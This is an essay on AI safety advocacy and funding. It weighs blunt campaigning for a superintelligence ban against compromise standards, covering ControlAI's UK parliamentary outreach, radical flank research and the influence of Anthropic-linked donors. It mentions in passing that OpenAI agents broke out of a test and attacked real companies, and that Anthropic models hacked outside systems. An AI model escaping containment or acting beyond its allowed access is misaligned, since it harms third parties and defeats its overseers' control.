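Soares's main example was SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He had advised the drafters to be more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. A friend who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who had attacked AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies. He thought they had never understood that the bill was about extinction, partly because its contents were so modest. He argued that people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports, so the request looked "fishy".

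Soares conceded that the evidence fitted both readings. He also understated the bill's scope, since its liability rules went well beyond safety reports. Later events slightly favour his friend's view, because the much narrower SB 53 became law in September 2025. SB 53 shows that weakening a bill can work, but not whether a franker one would have failed, because nobody in California has introduced the bill Soares wanted.

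Soares's direct evidence was the early reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. Soares acknowledged that the rest of the evidence was selective. Few of the celebrities they cold-emailed replied, most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. His friend was surprised by the endorsements but still unsure that courage would have helped SB 1047, since success in 2025 doesn't show what would have worked in 2023. A retired general also risks much less by praising a book than a senator does by voting for a strict law.

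Several readers accepted Soares's advice about how to speak but disagreed with what he would have people say. One, who didn't believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, thought people should find the position they can state with confidence, which might be only that the risk is real and society is doing too little about it. Another warned against treating a contested belief as obvious, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid. Soares agreed that nobody should fake certainty. He objected to people who mainly fear superintelligence talking instead about terrorists and bioweapons because everyone can agree on those.

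### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

The campaign group ControlAI has tried speaking frankly on a larger scale. Alfour, who devised its strategy, wrote in February 2026 that experts had told the group that politicians could not hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and had advised it to stick to current issues. ControlAI instead sent cold emails to UK lawmakers, briefed those who replied and asked them to support a public statement. In little more than a year it had briefed more than 150 of them, and 112 had signed.

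Alfour concluded that most lawmakers had never heard the case and that persuading them was the easiest step. He used the name "the Spectre" for what had kept the AI safety field from trying this sooner, an undirected pattern in which the field keeps finding respectable alternatives to telling politicians about extinction. His examples included technical research, model testing and think-tank work on lesser risks. Each is easy to defend on its own, and he thought one could see the pattern only by looking at them together.

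A critic in the comments found that only 35 of the 112 names were members of the House of Commons, which has 650, and that the rest were peers or members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Of five MPs the critic picked at random from the 35, one had given a speech on superintelligence, and the other four had said nothing about AI or had talked about deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres. For comparison, 33 MPs had signed an unrelated motion about AI that same month. The critic accepted that the work might be useful but saw no sign that it was better than the work of the groups Alfour was disparaging. The speech on superintelligence drew on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, the kind of work that Alfour counted as avoidance.

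Alfour replied that the essay's point was that a cluster of organisations had avoided talking about extinction and that their excuse, the Overton window, was wrong. He said it was not meant as a report on ControlAI's effectiveness. The signatures suggest that politicians were more willing to listen than the experts had predicted. But they don't show that other groups chose different work to avoid the subject, since some may have thought that work more useful. The critic answered that Alfour could not disparage that work without showing that his own achieved more. Habryka separately objected that ControlAI had earlier run a campaign against deepfakes that he considered misleading and guessed was really meant to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone.

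The total has since grown slowly. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza gave a figure of 125 on 5 May 2026, with 93 members of the Westminster Parliament and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign, and only about three of its staff did this work. ControlAI's web page *Superintelligent AI* later still put the UK figure at "over 125", and added more than 30 lawmakers in Canada. The list of supporters under ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* includes 44 MPs, about 7% of the Commons.

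lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it at or near the top for speed. The assessment comes from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, as they disclosed. It also looks less impressive if we count only MPs, whose support is harder to win and worth more. ControlAI's 44 in sixteen months is about 33 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate bill, has averaged about 35 a year since 2020, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 in about twelve months. On the other hand, those campaigns began with issues that every MP already knew about, and the People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's support within ten days. For a subject that almost no legislator had discussed, keeping pace with Zero Hour is a good result.

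This statement is milder than Alfour's rhetoric, which limits how much a signature is worth. It attributes the concern about extinction to scientists and company heads, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A lawmaker could sign it and still oppose a ban. One reader of Alfour's essay similarly distinguished fake political acts, such as signing a vague statement, from real ones, such as passing a law that stops someone making money. Alfour answered that he wanted a sequence of public acts, each harder than the last.

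Part of this sequence has happened. In a House of Lords debate, a peer asked the government to recognise that superintelligence threatens extinction and to prevent its development in Britain (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Lord Hunt, one of the signatories, argued for an international moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Then in September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ask him to back it. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Their letter is much better evidence than the original statement, because in it they ask for something specific that the government opposes.

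The government declined to back the bill, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected it to make little progress without that support. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers said they were exploring narrower action on national security risks. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked real companies that summer. That would have pushed ministers towards such action without any campaign, though a supporter of blunt campaigning could see it as the smaller concession that a large demand usually produces.

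Burnham became much more engaged in the autumn, and by early December he had promised to push for major safeguards before the G20 summit in Manchester in 2027. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks* credited a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. Alfour had named such institutes among the alternatives to honest campaigning, but officials at this one seem to have influenced the prime minister. ControlAI may have helped earlier, since it had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Burnham did not take over until July, and lgonza found that industry had nearly nine times as many voices as everyone else in the technology department's meetings on AI.

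### What the refusers will accept

Frankness and refusal are separate choices. A group can back a weak bill while saying openly that it is weak, as ARI did with SB 53, or refuse to back it and never explain why. Most people who call for frankness accept some partial measures.

In a footnote, Soares suggested that someone talking to a senator who doesn't share their fears could state their belief, offer to discuss the reasons and propose to "work together in areas where our interests overlap". That approach would let someone at MIRI help with a modest bill, so long as they didn't pretend it dealt with the main danger. PauseAI, a protest movement, demands a moratorium on large training runs, but its members also meet legislators and have given members of the European Parliament a draft resolution.

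ControlAI has itself backed a partial measure. It helped Sobel with an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres in an emergency, as its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes. Under the amendment, companies could keep building more capable models until something went wrong. Yet when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development in September 2026, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, rejected the idea. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only a ban, not a slowdown, would address the risk of extinction.

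ControlAI can consistently support a shutdown power and oppose pacing, though both fall short of a ban, because they would affect the demand for a ban differently. A legislator who votes for emergency shutdown powers has accepted that AI could cause an emergency, and the amendment would also have put a definition of superintelligence into law. Someone who accepts pacing has accepted a different answer to the same problem, proposed by the companies that a ban would stop. In terms of the formula for when to endorse, ControlAI seems to back a weak measure when it expects the measure to make a strong one more likely, and to oppose it when it expects the measure to make a strong one less likely. Its supporters and Christiano could agree on that rule but would disagree about which measures satisfy it.

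### Does an uncompromising wing help the moderates?

People who demand a ban may change what more moderate campaigners can achieve, even if they never get the ban. Social movement researchers call this the radical flank effect. It is positive if the moderates gain support because they look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they lose support because the public comes to dislike the whole movement.

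In the best-known experiments, participants supported a moderate group more when its movement also had a radical one. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online studies with 2,772 participants in all, one on animal rights and a preregistered one on climate. The researchers attributed the effect to contrast with the radicals, which made the moderates seem less radical. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced the effect, but radical aims alone did not.

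A real protest gave a similar result. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 people before and after the protest. Within about two weeks, those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with the moderate group Friends of the Earth and to support it more. The study is more realistic than an online experiment but gives weaker evidence of cause, because the researchers couldn't choose who heard about the protest, and people who followed the news that week would also have seen more about climate change in general.

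Other experiments have had different results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint intended partly to check the earlier finding, found no sign that extreme protest helped a moderate group. Extreme protest reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax, and the more extreme the protest, the larger the drop. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues reported two experiments that used invented newspaper articles. Among 485 people who read about a British campaign over university catering, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. Among 455 who read about an American campaign against fracking, it lowered support for the radicals instead. In the second experiment, people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly.

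The studies are more consistent about the radicals themselves, who usually lose support. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and a colleague in which people identified less with movements that used extreme tactics. Whether radicals also harm their cause is less clear. In two studies covering 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, Nylund and colleagues found no evidence that they do, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). In a survey experiment, the Berlin researcher Philippe Joly likewise found that people disliked protests that blocked roads or buildings but didn't significantly change their minds about the protesters' goals.

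None of these studies tested AI advocacy, and they transfer to it poorly. The radicals in AI make radical demands but use quite conventional tactics. ControlAI sends emails and holds briefings, and a former animal welfare campaigner found the early AI protests tamer than many run by the campaigner's old employer. If Simpson and colleagues are right that tactics produce the effect, a polite request for a ban on superintelligence should produce little of it. The experiments also measured ordinary people's opinions of protest groups, whereas a safety standard usually depends on a few hundred legislators and officials.

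People who work in Washington describe a negative version that the experiments would miss. Newcomers meet with congressional staff, propose something like licensing and show that they don't know which coalitions matter. Six months later an established group brings a similar proposal, and the staff remember it as the amateurs' idea. Someone who heard this from many policy workers while evaluating a grant thought the problem was real, but worried that fear of it was keeping everyone inside the Overton window and so preventing the window from moving.

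Even a positive effect would have a drawback for people who want a ban, because it helps moderates, who in this dispute often back a compromise standard. METR drew on the same contrast that Simpson and colleagues measured when it called its scaling policies a pragmatic middle ground. Leahy and Alfour were complaining about the same effect that the researchers counted as help for the movement. A safety group that wants transparency laws should be glad that someone else is demanding a ban. The group demanding the ban gains only if the moderates' success later makes a ban easier to win, or if legislators give moderates something stronger than they would have offered otherwise.

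### Good cops and bad cops in animal welfare

Campaigners for farm animals divide these roles deliberately, and some people in AI safety want to copy them. Groups such as Compassion in World Farming work closely with food companies, while others, such as The Humane League, are willing to run hostile publicity campaigns against companies that refuse. Lewis Bollard, who made animal welfare grants at Open Philanthropy, credited advocates with about 3,000 new corporate policies over a decade. Of the companies whose deadline for using only cage-free eggs had passed, 88% had kept the promise, an unusually high rate for voluntary commitments.

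But the hostile groups in this example were asking for a compromise. A cage-free barn is still a farm, which is why some animal advocates think such reforms are a mistake. The Humane League fought companies hard over a modest standard, whereas PauseAI campaigns mildly for a sweeping one. So the animal welfare record is evidence that outside pressure can make companies adopt and keep a compromise standard, but it is much weaker evidence on whether uncompromising demands work.

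The former animal welfare campaigner explained why even that lesson might not apply to AI. A company gives in when a campaign threatens to cost it more than the reform would. Cage-free eggs raise the price of one ingredient by a limited amount, so a moderately large campaign can be enough to make a company switch. An AI company may fear that slowing down would lose it the whole market, and a boycott or bad press is unlikely to cost it that much. The campaigner later became less sure, because even a few weeks of disruption is expensive in a close race, and activists might be able to threaten that.

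The food campaigns also made precise demands. Campaigners asked companies to meet published guidelines that someone could check, because a promise to strive for happy animals would have meant nothing. When nobody yet knew which breeds of chicken suffered least, they got companies to promise to follow whatever an independent certifier decided after finishing its research. The campaigner saw no equivalent certifier in AI at the time, and feared that companies would readily make promises too vague for anyone to hold them to. A scaling policy that leaves its hardest section blank is such a promise, unless someone outside the company has the authority to fill it in.

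## Does funding favour groups that accept compromise?

AI safety has few large donors, and some of the largest have invested in Anthropic, one of the companies that these campaigns aim to restrain. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

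Conservative critics cite the same connections against the groups that do get money. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, reported that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI's harms. These critics often suspect a commercial motive. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), Anthropic's opponents say it wants to use regulation to hinder competitors, while the company says its worries about safety are authentic.

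Elmore thinks people who want strict rules don't get the money, and the conservatives think it goes to people who want any rules at all. Both could be right if the rules that suit Anthropic best are moderate, strict enough to burden a rival but not to stop Anthropic. Its staff would then donate to groups in the middle rather than at either end. Transformer expected roughly that pattern, and thought PauseAI, MIRI and groups that want less regulation were unlikely to get much. But donors who sincerely believe in moderate regulation would give in the same way, so we can't infer the donors' motive from the grants.

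The evidence for both charges consists mostly of relationships. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (The Blaze, 2026) calls METR "not as independent as advertised". Anthropic had just asked METR to investigate four incidents in which its models hacked into outside systems. The article cites METR's origins in a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also cites the ties that METR's head had as a student to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. These facts suggest a shared outlook, which can bias a reviewer. But the article gives no example of METR softening a finding, and METR takes no money from AI companies.

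Elmore can point to a financial link. Coefficient's main donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. They moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That removes the motive of personal profit, but a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had argued that investors still have a subtler one, because they take pride in a successful company and its success gives them more to donate. The commenter nonetheless thought the foundation's leaders were sincere.

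Elmore's charge doesn't fit one donor with a similar stake. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has invested in both Anthropic and DeepMind, yet according to another commenter the fund has supported PauseAI. Tallinn lets other people choose the grants because of his conflict of interest. So an investor in Anthropic can still fund its opponents, at least when someone else picks the recipients.

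### How selection works without an order

Suppose 64 groups apply for grants, and half of them will endorse compromise standards while the other half won't. A foundation funds half of the groups that will and a quarter of those that won't, which leaves 16 and 8. If it renews grants at the same rates, 8 and 2 remain. If a legislator then asks these 10 groups about a bill that sets compromise standards, 80% will support it, even though the applicants were evenly split and no group changed its position.

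This can happen even if the foundation has no opinion about compromise. It might prefer research to lobbying, and research groups seldom have to say whether they would accept a bill. American tax law also favours research over lobbying. Donors can't deduct gifts to 501(c)(4)s, the kind of nonprofit that mainly lobbies, and many foundations and company matching schemes can't give to them at all. A former employee of one 501(c)(4) estimated that these limits make about 38% of American giving unavailable to such groups.

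A grantmaker's background can matter too. Someone who came from research may find it easier to judge a paper than a lobbyist's year of meetings in Congress, and so may ask friends in Washington about the lobbyist. If those friends value good relations with companies, their preference will influence the grant even if the grantmaker doesn't share it.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) in Washington, ran out of money in 2025. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said its mission was to convince Congress to pass laws that would significantly change AI developers' incentives. In April 2024 the centre published its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which a former employee described as a licensing scheme. Frontier developers would have to submit to private audits, and a small government office could block a model's deployment if it found the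 audit unsatisfactory.

Under the bill, people who together suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could also sue, and a developer could not escape liability by handing risky work to a partner too poor to pay. The largest data centres would have to know who their customers were. In April 2025 the centre revised the bill to appeal to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on officials. The bill did not require a pause, though Green-Lowe wanted the government to be able to impose one.

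In under two years, with at most ten full-time staff, the centre held 20 events and 406 meetings with congressional staff. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, though none of the three passed. The centre endorsed about a dozen other bills and was the only listed endorser of one, on screening orders for synthetic DNA. It also had an annual plan of smaller requests, such as protection for whistleblowers. Because the centre asked for a strong law but backed weaker ones in the meantime, it is an imperfect test of whether funders punish groups that refuse to compromise.

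Green-Lowe published the funders' replies. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, wrote that it held the centre's policy thinking "in high regard" but doubted its "political aptitudes". It found the lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still below the especially high bar it set for 501(c)(4) groups. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, praised the centre's work and said it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund.

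A manager at another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, feared that the centre had given up the clarity of its message about extinction to gain political influence, or soon would. Green-Lowe replied by citing three recent articles in which the centre had been open about the risk of extinction. The manager's worry was nearly the opposite of the one Elmore's charge implies, and we would not expect it if all funders had been looking for accommodating groups.

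Green-Lowe complained that major funders used no formal criteria. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. Applicants could see in advance how judges would score them. For example, a rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgment, but weighed them "holistically". Green-Lowe never learned how many bills it would have expected the centre to amend for $2 million, or whether that was the test. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5, but had no written criteria for what earned a point.

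Green-Lowe showed a draft of this critique to the five largest institutional funders and said that none of their corrections affected his main point. One grantmaker defended the vagueness, arguing that explicit targets invite padding, since a group judged on meetings can schedule hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the meetings' quality and still overrule the total score.

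Informal judgment leaves room for bias against troublesome groups and makes that bias hard for outsiders to detect. But Green-Lowe accused the funders of favouring research over advocacy, not of protecting Anthropic. He counted about four people with academic-style backgrounds on their grantmaking teams for every political advocate, and estimated that US AI governance as a whole had three researchers per advocate.

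The former employee thought five to one was more realistic, and estimated that direct advocacy received under 3% of AI safety funding. That figure is uncertain because it rests on public grant lists, which leave out many gifts, and on a rough adjustment for what they miss. The employee was 90% confident that the true share lay between 1% and 15%.

### Strong demands or a weak organisation?

The same employee began writing about the closure believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but decided this was too strong after talking to people who knew the funders. Several of these people blamed problems specific to the centre. It had hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early.

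Green-Lowe's account of the centre's history is consistent with this. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023, and many of the original team quit soon after the first professionals arrived that winter. The centre had hired Green-Lowe as legislative director, but he was also managing the staff and, until October 2024, writing every funding application. He thought a team averaging six people had achieved a lot in the circumstances. A funder could agree with him and still prefer to support a steadier organisation.

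The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the centre knowing what it stood for, so the centre's demands did not put off every funder. When the fund later turned it down, one adviser wrote that they were "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Those people may have had the experience to notice real weaknesses, or they may have accepted modest bills and disliked a group that asked for more.

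This case doesn't show whether funders disliked the centre's strong demands or doubted the organisation itself, because the centre gave them grounds for both. To tell which mattered, we would need to see how funders treated a well-run group with the same demands, or a badly run one with modest demands. The nearest comparison is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which received the only 501(c)(4) grant that the former employee could find on Open Philanthropy's public list. But it differs from the centre in both respects, with a bigger team that has more conventional policy experience and a broader, less alarming agenda. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the group's founder was paying for it himself in 2023. The group therefore existed before the grant, which looks more like a funder choosing an already moderate group than rewarding one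 for becoming moderate.

Whatever the funders' reasons, their decisions affected the field. The former employee knew of no other advocacy group then drafting legislation that strong. By December 2026, Congress nevertheless had a proposal for pre-release approval, without the group that had spent two years promoting the idea.

### What Open Philanthropy said it funds

Muehlhauser wrote in a post about Open Philanthropy's AI grants that the organisation turns down most of what it sees, often because another funder suits the project better, and that most guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He said most of its AI money had gone to training people and basic research, and less to advocacy for particular measures, because it was unsure how large the various risks were and what would reduce them. Green-Lowe complained about the same preference, but the reason Muehlhauser gave has nothing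 to do with Anthropic.

He also denied that the foundation wanted quiet grantees. He thought frontier companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that grantees criticised them "too infrequently". Some of the organisations it supported, he wrote, proposed policies that nearly every frontier company seemed to oppose. A colleague gathered examples of staff and grantees attacking the companies. When a reader queried the list, Muehlhauser found that it included two journalists at a publication the foundation had never funded. The remaining examples show that a grantee can criticise AI companies and keep its grant, but not whether critics get funded as often as comparable groups that stay silent.

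The discussion did bring out one acknowledged preference. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work, and Open Philanthropy made most of its grant recommendations to Good Ventures. Muehlhauser said other donors were willing to fund that work and that good proposals were scarcer than money. A commenter replied that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so its dislikes mattered far more than anyone else's. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, especially for his own team. The preference concerns party politics rather than compromise standards, but it shows that one couple's tastes can narrow a field's work even when their advisers want it to be broader. It is also unlikely to have helped persuade conservatives that safety groups are neutral.

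Rejected groups have had few other funders to turn to. Matsakis reported that Open Philanthropy had spent over $330 million on risks from future AI by 2023. In October 2025 it acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

### The money from Anthropic

Many of the new donors work at Anthropic, whose seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the pledge was worth about $37.8 billion. Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November at $83 each. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares between them, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, so 80% of their holding was worth about $112 billion at that price. That is about 14 times the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient has directed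 to all its causes since 2014.

Nobody can count on receiving the pledged money. The pledge is "voluntary, revocable" (quoted in Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. Much of the money may go to causes such as malaria or animal welfare. Giving it away would also do little to reduce the founders' control of the company. According to World Journal, they share 50.1% of the votes through a special class of stock, and a founder who gives away 98% of their ordinary shares can still take part in this arrangement.

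Other employees' gifts could matter sooner. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the company will add about $53 billion, matching longer-serving employees' gifts three to one. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of this money would go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Separately, Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund, whose first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*).

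Some of the likely recipients may also be asked to review the company. Anthropic's safety framework of February 2026 recommends that developers hire outside reviewers, and requires that those reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But a reviewer that owns no shares can still hope to receive some as a donation. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the framework, noted that many employees move in AI safety circles and "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews.

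The promised gifts are Anthropic shares, so their value depends on how the company performs. If a new law cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, the founders' pledge, valued at the offer price, would shrink by about $11 billion. A safety group that hopes for some of that money has a reason to prefer laws that Anthropic finds acceptable, even if no donor has mentioned it. Some groups probably consider this when deciding how hard to campaign.

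The new money could also make the field less dependent on any single donor. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and they don't all agree with its management. If a few thousand of them each decided where to give, more people would shape funding decisions than when the money comes from one couple's foundation. But newly rich people with little free time often let advisers choose for them, and Coefficient offers pooled funds to donors who give over $250,000 a year. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that he didn't expect the organisation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

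The prospect of donations has not stopped everyone from criticising Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They accused the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported that the centre also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

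Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety by 2023. A group seeking Anthropic's money would have been unlikely to choose that week to attack the company. The statement is strong evidence against the claim that safety groups as a whole are an arm of Anthropic, or that money from Moskovitz reliably buys silence. It is weaker evidence about a small group with one funder and six months of cash, which has more to lose by offending people than a famous organisation does.

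### Public First Action

In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million directly to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Most people saw the gift as election money. Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, described it as a way to counter Leading the Future, a political fund that supports lighter regulation and planned to spend $125 million.

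Two months later Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had barred use of the gift to influence federal elections. Neither side had mentioned this until Transformer asked whether the gift broke the law against political contributions by government contractors. In July Anthropic added $20 million, as Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported, and said neither gift could be used to influence a federal, state or local race.

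Individuals gave without that restriction. Amodei gave $1 million to an allied super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Hindustan Times reports in *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* that other employees gave the super PAC $2.15 million in a single quarter.

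The restriction is also weaker than it seems. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) must spend less than half its money on elections. Each dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spends on education therefore lets it spend almost another dollar on candidates, if other donors provide it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic, alongside OpenAI and several investors, among donors who gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups to try to elect favourable candidates. That describes the personal donations of Anthropic's executives and employees fairly well, but the company's restricted gifts poorly.

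The mistaken belief helped Public First Action for two months. Transformer argued that politicians may have felt safer supporting strict rules because they thought a rich company would help them if they were attacked. Hopes of gifts from Anthropic's staff could similarly affect safety groups before anyone donates any shares.

Public First Action's aims overlap heavily with its donor's. It supports safety standards, transparency and whistleblower protection, and Anthropic said when announcing its second gift that "transparency alone is insufficient". The company was therefore paying for a campaign that went further than the state laws it had already backed. That counts against the idea that Anthropic always funds support for the weakest standard on offer, but it is compatible with the idea that Anthropic funds support for whatever standard it currently prefers. A conservative would call this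 buying regulation, and Elmore could point out that Anthropic is not giving $40 million to a group that wants its research stopped.

### Who refuses whose money

Safety groups differ widely in what they will accept. Transformer compared their rules in March 2026:

| Organisation | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Takes none from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
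| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Have published no conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from frontier developers' employees |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Takes none from frontier developers and, at present, none from their employees |

METR told Transformer that its practice is generally much stricter than its rule, and that it has turned down donations to be, and appear, impartial. That deserves credit, but donors and critics can't check an unwritten practice. Taken literally, the rule would allow a large gift from an Anthropic engineer who has no dealings with METR. METR also depends on developers for access, and no donation policy can change that.

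The Tarbell Center's policy, the strictest in the table, also has a gap. The centre refuses gifts from Anthropic employees, but its publication, Transformer, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic. If employees start to give through Coefficient's pooled funds or similar schemes, a rule about direct gifts won't cover their money. A better rule would require checking where an intermediary's money came from and would cap the share of a group's budget that can depend on any one company's stock.

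A group without a policy isn't necessarily compromised. The Center for AI Safety had not published one as of March, and it attacked Anthropic in November. MIRI is unlikely to receive many gifts from Anthropic's staff because it wants governments to stop the work that Anthropic does. Written rules matter most for evaluators, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a report is mild because the model is safe or because the reviewer is hopeful.

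### What data would settle it

Lists of grants can't show whether funders favour groups that accept compromise, because they leave out the groups that were turned down. A funder could give its applications to an independent researcher, who would remove each group's policy demands and ask experienced advocates to rate its staff, plans and record. If groups that want strict rules still got less money than equally rated groups that accept modest ones, that would lend a good deal of support to Elmore's suspicion about selection. If equally rated groups got similar amounts, the funders' explanation for cases like the Center for AI Policy would look right. The comparison would work better with the written scores that Green-Lowe asked for.

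Funders may reward groups for softening their views, as well as select groups that already accept compromise. To look for reward, the researcher could compare what each group said about company policies and bills before its first grant, during the grant and after losing it. If a group's views softened shortly before it applied, with no change in the evidence or the political alternatives, that would be a sign of reward.

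An essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum predicts that, if the worry about Anthropic's money is justified, wealth from its shares will supply over 40% of AI safety nonprofit funding within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on developers will grow more slowly than the rest. The essayist would concede being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. The growth prediction has the same flaw as the Center for AI Policy case, since a group can also grow slowly because it is badly run.

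A clearer test will be possible in spring 2027, when most Anthropic employees can start giving away their shares. Some groups will take the money and others will refuse it under rules they adopted beforehand. If the two sets of groups judge the company similarly before the gifts arrive and differently a year or two later, the money is a likely explanation. Someone would have to start recording each group's statements now to have a baseline from before the first gifts.

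## How leaders, company access and expert panels shape an endorsement

Funding affects which groups survive long enough to be asked for an endorsement. Whether a group gives one also depends on who makes its decisions, what it needs from the company, and who else helps write the text. The best-documented cases ended in a public quarrel, so they may not be typical.

### Who speaks for a group

Every signatory to a coalition letter signs the same text. An organisation that dislikes a sentence can ask for a change, sign anyway or stay out, and readers see only whether it signed. Sponsoring a bill is a bigger commitment, because legislators keep amending the bill after the sponsor publicly backs it. If the amendments weaken the bill, the sponsor has to defend a text it no longer likes or publicly withdraw its support.

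In 2025, some child-safety advocates turned against SB 243, a California bill they had supported on companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support. According to CalMatters (2025), they objected that technology companies had won too many concessions when legislators amended it. Common Sense Media and another of these groups, Tech Oversight, switched their backing to AB 1064, a stricter bill. SB 243 became law without their support, which shows that a group may withdraw its endorsement too late to affect whether a bill passes.

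California's legislature does let groups register more than a yes or a no. In April 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026) summarised where groups stood on a later chatbot bill:

| Position on AB 2023 | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Support | California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), Mothers Against Media Addiction, Transparency Coalition.AI |
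| Support, while urging a stronger bill | Encode, Children Now, Parents Rise |
| Support if amended | Consumer Attorneys of California, Fathom, Oakland Privacy |
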